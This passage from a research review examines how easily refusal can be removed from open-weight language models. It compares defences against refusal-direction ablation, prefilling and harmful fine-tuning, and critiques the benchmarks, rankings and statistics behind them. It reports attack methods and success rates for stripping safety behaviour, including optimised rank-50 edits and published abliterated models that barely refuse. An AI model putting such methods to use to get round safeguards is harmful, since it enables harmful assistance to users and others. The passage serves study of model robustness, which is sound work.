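| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 99% |

Latent adversarial training appears very effective against prefilling and the affine edit, but it hardly helps against the automated search. That search was the most harmful attack on all eight undefended models, but it had little success against INSEP on most of them. This would make sense if the search starts from the difference in means and INSEP has removed most of that difference.

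#### Low harm from broken models

AMRA has the lowest harm under all four weight edits in the table, but nearly half of the model's replies were incoherent. For example, when asked how to make a realistic replica of a document for a prank, a defended model produced headings about "Document Number 001" and then fragments that were only partly in English.

Across the benchmark, AMRA mostly either left refusal removable or damaged the model. Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B stayed coherent, but the automated search still reached harm scores of 0.53 on Llama and 0.73 on Mistral. On Gemma-2-2B and both OLMo models, the search's harm scores were about 0.01, but only 19% to 57% of replies were coherent.

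Some models evade instead of breaking down. When a blogger asked for a controversial headline, an ART model asked what the user meant by "controversial" and "strong emotions". Brugere and colleagues checked whether such evasions merely delayed a harmful answer. They took 163 evasive replies to harmful prompts and continued each conversation by encouraging the model to go on or repeating the request. None of the next replies was harmful, and 159 repeated the earlier evasion word for word.

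INSEP itself breaks in this way without its behavioural constraints. Without the term for answering harmless prompts, Qwen2.5-7B refused 29% of them, only 59% of its replies were coherent, and its composite score fell from 0.88 to 0.49, even though harm after ablation fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

#### How much weight the ranking can bear

Brugere and colleagues designed both INSEP and the benchmark, chose the composite score and ran the competing methods. ReFAT, ART and AMRA have no public code, so they rebuilt them from the published papers. Their ReFAT result is especially hard to reconcile with earlier work. Yu and colleagues reported that ReFAT reduced the success of ablation on a Mistral 7B model from 85.6% to 21.1%, but in the benchmark, ReFAT reduced harm after ablation only from 0.72 to 0.59 on Mistral-7B. Averaged over all eight models, ReFAT was worse than no defence. The studies use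 different prompts and harm measures, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about the reconstruction.

ART may also have been at a disadvantage. Brugere and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and say that ART's published learning rate is too low for this kind of training. They raised the rate for two base models and kept the published one for the other six. Kuo and colleagues propose ART as an addition to other defences, but the benchmark tests it alone.

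To see how much tuning mattered, the researchers tried 100 configurations of each of five defences on Qwen2.5-7B. The best composite scores were 0.949 for INSEP, 0.763 for circuit breakers, 0.743 for AMRA, 0.730 for ART and 0.398 for ReFAT. INSEP still led, but three competitors did much better than with their default settings. The tuned circuit-breaker model still had a harm score of 0.82 after ordinary ablation. The search had optimised only against the affine edit and prefilling, and its result was safe mainly against those and similar attacks.

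The grid also omits important competitors, so it doesn't show whether INSEP is better than any of them. It doesn't include extended refusals or DeepRefusal, and decoy directions and *Bait-and-Recover* appeared too late for the evaluation.

The most serious gap is in the attacks tested. They use activations from the defended model, but none optimises a direction by testing what changes that model's behaviour, as Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search does. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe INSEP as making the direction harder to estimate. A smaller change to the attacks, estimating the direction from more positions in the prompt, was enough to weaken the defence, and worst-case harm on Llama-3.2-1B reached 0.33. Training INSEP on those positions too reduced it to 0.13.

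### Defences against retraining, tested with simple edits

Other researchers have tried to make refusal survive fine-tuning. TAR simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses afterwards. SEAM tries to make any fine-tuning step towards harmful answers also worsen the model's ordinary answers. Kuo and colleagues asked whether attackers could bypass both defences without fine-tuning, by using ablation or prefilling.

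The table gives the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered on three test sets.

| Test set | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
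| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against ablation on two of the sets. TAR did better, but a second table in the same paper reports higher attack success against it under what should be the same attack, with 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench. The HarmBench difference is too large to be explained by rounding. The 77% figure fits better with the rest of the second table, where trying more edits steadily raised attack success.

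*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports Kuo and colleagues' results as 79% to 98% success against the defended models and 99% without a defence. Those numbers don't match the results above, which range from 26% to 96% with a defence and from 85% to 97% without one. Kuo and colleagues' abstract gives 16% to 96% for ablation and prefilling across all the defended models. Either set of figures supports the conclusion that fine-tuning defences can fail against simple edits, but if the lower figures are right, TAR may have helped more.

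The measure also favours the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 edited versions of a model and counted a prompt as answered if any version answered it. With only one version, chosen on separate validation prompts, success against SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench but only 8% on HarmBench. With five versions, success on HarmBench reached 90%. Attackers with the weights can keep several versions, so the combined count is realistic for a determined attacker, but it isn't the success rate of a single rank-one edit.

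Neither defence trains the model to refuse without its usual refusal direction, so there is little reason to expect either to protect against ablation. ART does so by including ablation in its training objective. Kuo and colleagues report that ART reduced the success of ablation, prefilling and the two combined by 10% to 20%. If these are percentage points, ablation would still succeed against SEAM on more than half of the prompts. In the INSEP benchmark, ART alone reduced average harm from 0.50 to 0.35. On Llama-3.2-1B it kept harm below 0.1 under every attack, though a third of that model's answers were evasive.

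### Removal by retraining

The only direct comparison among these studies suggests that resistance to ablation does not carry over to retraining on harmful examples. Brugere and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each defended version of Llama-3.2-1B on harmful data and compared the result with that of the worst weight edit.

| Defence | Harm after the worst weight edit | Harm after retraining |
|---|---|---|
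| INSEP | 0.146 | 0.717 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.286 | 0.705 |
| AMRA | 0.527 | 0.716 |
| No defence | 0.832 | 0.727 |
| Booster | 0.701 | 0.759 |
| ART | 0.049 | 0.762 |
| ReFAT | 0.637 | 0.769 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.004 | 0.790 |

After retraining, every defended model was about as harmful as the undefended one. ART had almost completely blocked the weight edits, yet after retraining its model was slightly more harmful than the undefended one. Latent adversarial training had an even lower harmfulness score before retraining, but only because the edited model refused everything. Booster, which is designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, gave no benefit. These results come from one small model and one retraining procedure, and larger models might behave differently.

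Adding refusal directions can make ablation harder, but it should do little to prevent removal by retraining. Suppose five separate parts each add to a refusal score, so an ablation attacker has to find and remove five directions. Retraining on harmful answers produces a gradient for all five parts, so one training step can weaken them together without anyone identifying them. Retraining can also leave all five intact and weaken their connection to the words of a refusal.

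Measurements inside fine-tuned models support the idea that fine-tuning breaks the connection between detecting harm and refusing. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples each. The models then complied with a set of cybersecurity requests at least 97% of the time. Linear classifiers trained on the later layers could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.97, about as well as before fine-tuning.

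Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found the same separation in six retrained models. But they also found that base models without safety training separated the prompts almost as well. Much of the information that distinguishes harmful prompts therefore comes from pretraining, so its survival doesn't show that the refusal mechanism has survived.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether freezing part of the network, so that training could not change it, would preserve refusal. In each retrained model, they replaced the activations at one layer with those of the original model and found the depth at which this restored refusal. They then froze every layer up to that depth, which was at least half of the network, and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. Explicit refusals still fell from above 90% to 3% or less in all six models, and the damage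 moved to the unfrozen layers.

A safety classifier still rated fewer replies as unsafe after retraining with freezing than after unrestricted retraining. The drop was largest in OLMo-2-13B, from about 90% to between 23% and 63%, depending on the training run. Many of these replies gave warnings or legal cautions without explicitly refusing. Freezing also preserved refusal in some models when the training data contained only a few harmful examples, so it could help someone who includes such examples by accident.

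The damage retraining does to refusal can also be low-dimensional. After short training runs that changed only attention layers in four models, removing the two strongest directions from the weight changes restored refusal. Longer or broader training weakened this repair in Llama-3.1-8B. An attacker who deliberately spread the changes over more directions defeated it, gaining the kind of resistance to low-rank edits that developers want for refusal.

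Defences are more effective when the developer controls the retraining. Tian and colleagues' SafeHold keeps the model's first-token predictions close to those of the original model and trains it on complete refusals to a few trusted prompts. On average, it reduced attack success by 72 percentage points compared with unprotected fine-tuning. Asif and Amiri instead penalise changes within the original model's refusal cone, and report attack success rates close to those of the model before fine-tuning. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can impose either method on its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights and wants harmful answers can train without them.

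## Comparisons of released models

Researchers added most of the defences described so far to already released models. But developers have changed their own safety training too, so newer open-weight models might resist removal without any added defence. The developer of one optimised removal method claims that direction-based edits, which estimate refusal directions and remove them, work easily on older models but often fail on the latest ones. If so, refusal may be spread over more directions in newer models, though they could also resist these edits for other reasons.

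### Five pairs of older and newer models

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young tested this claim on five pairs of chat models. Each pair has an older and a newer release from the same family, published 9 to 23 months apart. The models in four of the pairs have 22 to 32 billion parameters each, and those in the fifth have 7 and 4 billion.

Young edited every model with at least three direction-based methods, whose edits have a rank of one to six. Most of these methods assume a single refusal direction, and one assumes several. The optimised method assumes nothing about directions and makes an edit of rank 50. All the methods had the same search budget and the same limit on how far an edit could shift the model's first-token predictions on harmless prompts. Young then gave each edited model 972 held-out harmful prompts and used WildGuard to count the remaining refusals.

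The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. The direction-based column averages the methods.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After the optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
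| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

There is no uniform trend. Averaged over the four larger pairs, newer models kept 12.8 points more refusal than older ones after direction-based edits, but the 95% interval runs from −13.9 to +39.5.

Some of the increases also reflect how often the models refused before editing. The newer large Qwen model refused 13.1 points more than its predecessor before editing and 10.7 points more afterwards, so direction-based edits removed slightly more refusal from the newer model. The two unedited OLMo models differed by less than one point, so starting refusal explains almost none of the 36.9-point gap between them after editing.

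The Gemma result also depended on the choice of prompts. Young had compiled 200 of the 972 prompts, all requests for malicious code, and took the rest from public collections. On the code requests, direction-based edits left 49.3 points more refusal in the newer Gemma model than in the older one, but on the public prompts they left 6.8 points less. The OLMo increase was 45.2 points on the public prompts, so it doesn't depend on Young's collection.

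### How much could be chance

The search for an edit is partly random, and Young ran it only once per method on each of the eight larger models. For the two small models, a second run changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. After the optimised edit, the newer small model's refusal rate was 14.2 points higher than the older one's in the first run but no higher in the second.

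Young used these repeats to estimate the variation in the larger pairs in two ways. One assumes a standard deviation of 9.2 points for every edited model. The other assumes that refusal rates near 0% or 100% vary less than rates near 50%:

standard deviation ≈ 0.83 × p × (1 − p)

where p is the refusal rate. This gives about 4 points at a rate of 5% and 21 points at 50%.

The two assumptions can lead to different conclusions. After the optimised edit, the older large Qwen model refused 6.1% of the prompts and the newer one 40.4%. Under the first assumption, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 13 points, so a gap of 34.4 points is unlikely to be chance. Under the second, the standard deviation is about 21 points. The gap is only 1.7 times that, so it could be chance, as could the decrease in Gemma. Of the post-edit differences in the table, only the OLMo increase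 after direction-based edits is unlikely to be chance under both assumptions. Even this conclusion depends on assuming that models with around 30 billion parameters vary about as much between runs as the two small ones.

### Whether the OLMo result shows more dimensions

The share of prompts refused after each edit is some evidence that refusal is spread over more directions in the newer OLMo model. The third row gives results for a refined one-direction edit designed to damage the rest of the model less.

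| Edit | OLMo-2-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 84.1% | 89.9% |
| One direction, difference in means | 33.5% | 68.3% | 74.3% |
| One direction, refined | 3.6% | 65.0% | 14.0% |
| Several directions | 27.3% | 41.7% | 38.0% |
| Optimised, rank 50 | 13.3% | 10.8% | 40.4% |

In OLMo-2, removing one direction was nearly enough. In Olmo-3.1, neither one-direction edit worked well, removing several directions worked better, and the rank-50 edit worked best. We would expect this pattern if refusal had come to depend on several directions.

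But the edits differ in more than rank. In Qwen3.8-27B, the refined one-direction edit left much less refusal than the rank-50 edit. Too low a rank can't explain the rank-50 edit's worse result, because an edit that may change 50 directions can also change just one. Its optimisation must have used a less suitable objective or failed to find a good solution. The two one-direction edits also left very different amounts of refusal in this model (74.3% and 14.0%), so a poor result from one such edit doesn't show that one direction is too few.

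The figures for Olmo-3.1 could therefore reflect poor edits too. Young also tested other people's published edits of the same models. One version of Olmo-3.1 refused only 0.7% of the prompts and one of Qwen3.8-27B only 1.4%, and their average capability stayed within one point of the original models. Refusal in both models could therefore be removed with little loss in average capability, though the refusal rates don't show how many directions the edits changed.

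A change of architecture can also weaken an edit without changing the geometry of refusal. The OLMo and Gemma models rescale each entry of the output of every attention and MLP block before adding it to the residual stream. Suppose an edit removes the direction (0.6, 0.8) from a block's output, leaving (4, −3), which has no component along that direction. If the model then halves the second entry, it adds (4, −1.5) to the residual stream, and this vector has a component of 1.2 along the removed direction.

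When Young corrected the refined edit for this rescaling, refusals fell by a further 7.5 points in Olmo-3.1 and 3.1 points in OLMo-2. This narrowed the gap between the two models only from 61.4 to 57.0 points, so rescaling explains little of it. The correction reduced refusals more in Gemma-4-31B, by 19.9 points, but the edited model's average capability was 21.4 points below the original's. Young did not correct the other direction-based edits or test other differences between the models, such as their attention patterns.

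Later layers could also compensate for an edit. If they did so more strongly in Olmo-3.1, the model would keep more of its refusals even if a single direction controlled refusal at every layer. Young did not measure this compensation or the rank of refusal in any of the models.

Young mentions Labunets's finding on varied refusal openings as one possible explanation for the OLMo result. Researchers could check this by counting the different ways refusals begin in each release's training data, which the Allen Institute publishes. To measure the dimension of refusal more directly, they could apply one method to both models and vary only the number of directions it removes.

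### A wider comparison of 24 models

If newer models resist removal because they are larger, size should predict resistance across many models. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) tested the same kind of direction-based edit at increasing strengths on 24 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters. The researchers estimated the directions from cybersecurity prompts because they wanted a model to help with authorised security work but still refuse other harmful requests. They counted refusal phrases in the replies to 360 harmful prompts from public benchmarks.

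They classed 12 models as highly susceptible, seven as partly susceptible and five as resistant. They also call GLM-4.7 fully resistant in the text, although their inventory lists it as partly susceptible. Model size did not reliably predict susceptibility. At the strongest setting, refusals fell by 22.8 points in Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and not at all in the 123-billion-parameter Mistral-Large. The drop also varied greatly within one family, from 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B to 1.4 in Qwen3-14B. No model's MMLU accuracy fell by more than 2.8 points.

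Hadetskyi and colleagues consider the type of safety training the best predictor of how far refusals fall. Refusals typically fell by about 30 points in models trained with direct preference optimisation. For models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, they give a range of only 5 to 8 points. But all the GRPO models in the study are Qwen3 models, so the effect of the training method can't be separated from everything else Qwen's developers did. Refusals also fell by 38.9 points in one of these models, Qwen3-8B, which is far outside the stated range. A smaller drop can also mean that a model refused less to begin with.

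"Resistant" here means only that this cybersecurity-focused edit had little effect. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can remove refusal from models such as Mistral-Large, but those methods remove it across all subjects. They also classed a 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small as resistant. In Young's tests, however, the refined one-direction edit reduced refusals in Mistral Small 3.2, which is the same size, from 73.6% to 4.0%.

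#### Removing refusal for one subject

In Kimi K2, the edit mostly reduced refusals of cybersecurity requests. On the study's own test prompts, the refusal rate for these requests fell from 100% to 7%, while the rates for other subjects stayed between 44% and 100%. The effect was less selective on the public benchmarks, where refusals of cybercrime requests fell from 88% to 51% and refusals in the other categories fell by 6 to 24 percentage points.

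Hadetskyi and colleagues see this as support for multi-dimensional refusal. However, refusal could depend on one signal shared by all subjects, as in the earlier calculation for Joad and colleagues' categories. Ablating the cybersecurity direction would then remove all of the shared signal from cybersecurity prompts, but leave 1 − c of it in prompts on a subject whose direction has a cosine similarity of c with the cybersecurity direction. In five of the models, the average similarity between cybersecurity and each of the other subjects was 0.56 to 0.70, which would leave 30% to 44% of the signal. If that is still above the threshold, the model would keep refusing requests on other subjects, even though ablating the shared direction would end refusal for all of them.

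Refusal in the largest models is also reportedly spread over many layers, but this doesn't add dimensions if those layers all write along the same direction.

### Safety built into pretraining

Released models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of training. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) makes a better-controlled comparison of six 1.7-billion-parameter versions of SmolLM2, which differ in the safety measures applied to their pretraining data. One version used raw data, and another used only text that a classifier rated safe. A third also used unsafe text rewritten as educational or cautionary material. A fourth added tags marking harmful text, a fifth added dialogues with refusals, and the sixth combined all these measures.

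The researchers tested these six versions and four ordinary chat models before and after removing one direction. Each model received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and GPT-5 judged whether the model refused. On ten prompts that two people also labelled, GPT-5's judgements correlated with theirs at about 0.98.

Before the edit, the version with safe and rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other version, but the edit removed many of those refusals. Adding either tags or refusal dialogues reduced the loss, and the version with everything lost the least. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low throughout. Among the ordinary models, Llama 3.3 70B lost many refusals and Qwen3-14B lost none. Hadetskyi and colleagues found a similar result for the same Qwen model.

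Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining these measures spreads safety signals across the model's representations, while training on refusals alone leaves them fragile. But they didn't measure the geometry of those representations, and none of the six versions used refusal dialogues without the other measures. The version that added refusal dialogues to the safe and rewritten text held up fairly well.

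The samples were also small. With 50 harmful prompts, a refusal rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the study can't reliably rank versions that differ by a few points.

Their estimate of the refusal direction is a more serious problem. According to the paper, they subtracted each group's own average from its activations, for harmful and harmless prompts separately, then took the direction of greatest variance. This removes the difference between the two averages, so the resulting direction may mostly reflect differences among prompts within each group. A model could keep refusing after losing that direction even if one other direction controlled refusal. The edit did reduce refusals in several models, so the direction had some connection to refusal. But the most resistant versions would need testing with better estimates before anyone could conclude that their pretraining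 spread refusal over more dimensions.

### What developers say about removal

Developers' documents add little evidence that refusal has become harder to remove. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* reports major improvements in content safety over earlier Gemma models and few unjustified refusals. Its safety evaluation section describes tests of the models' outputs without safety filters, but none of whether refusal survives edits to the weights. In Young's study, the unedited Gemma-4-31B refused 89.3% of harmful prompts, and the optimised edit reduced this to 0.6%.

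OpenAI argues that assessments of open-weight models should cover the modifications a malicious party could feasibly make. Its paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the adversarial fine-tuning mentioned earlier reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero while keeping its general abilities. OpenAI justified the release partly by comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models, at least one of which already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests.

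CTC West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, states that no major laboratory that publishes open weights has publicly said whether its newest large models resist the removal of refusal. Developers may have tested this privately. The article calls for testing resistance before release, and cites Kimi K3 as an example of a model whose resistance is unknown to outsiders. Moonshot AI published the weights of this 2.8-trillion-parameter model on July 27, 2026.
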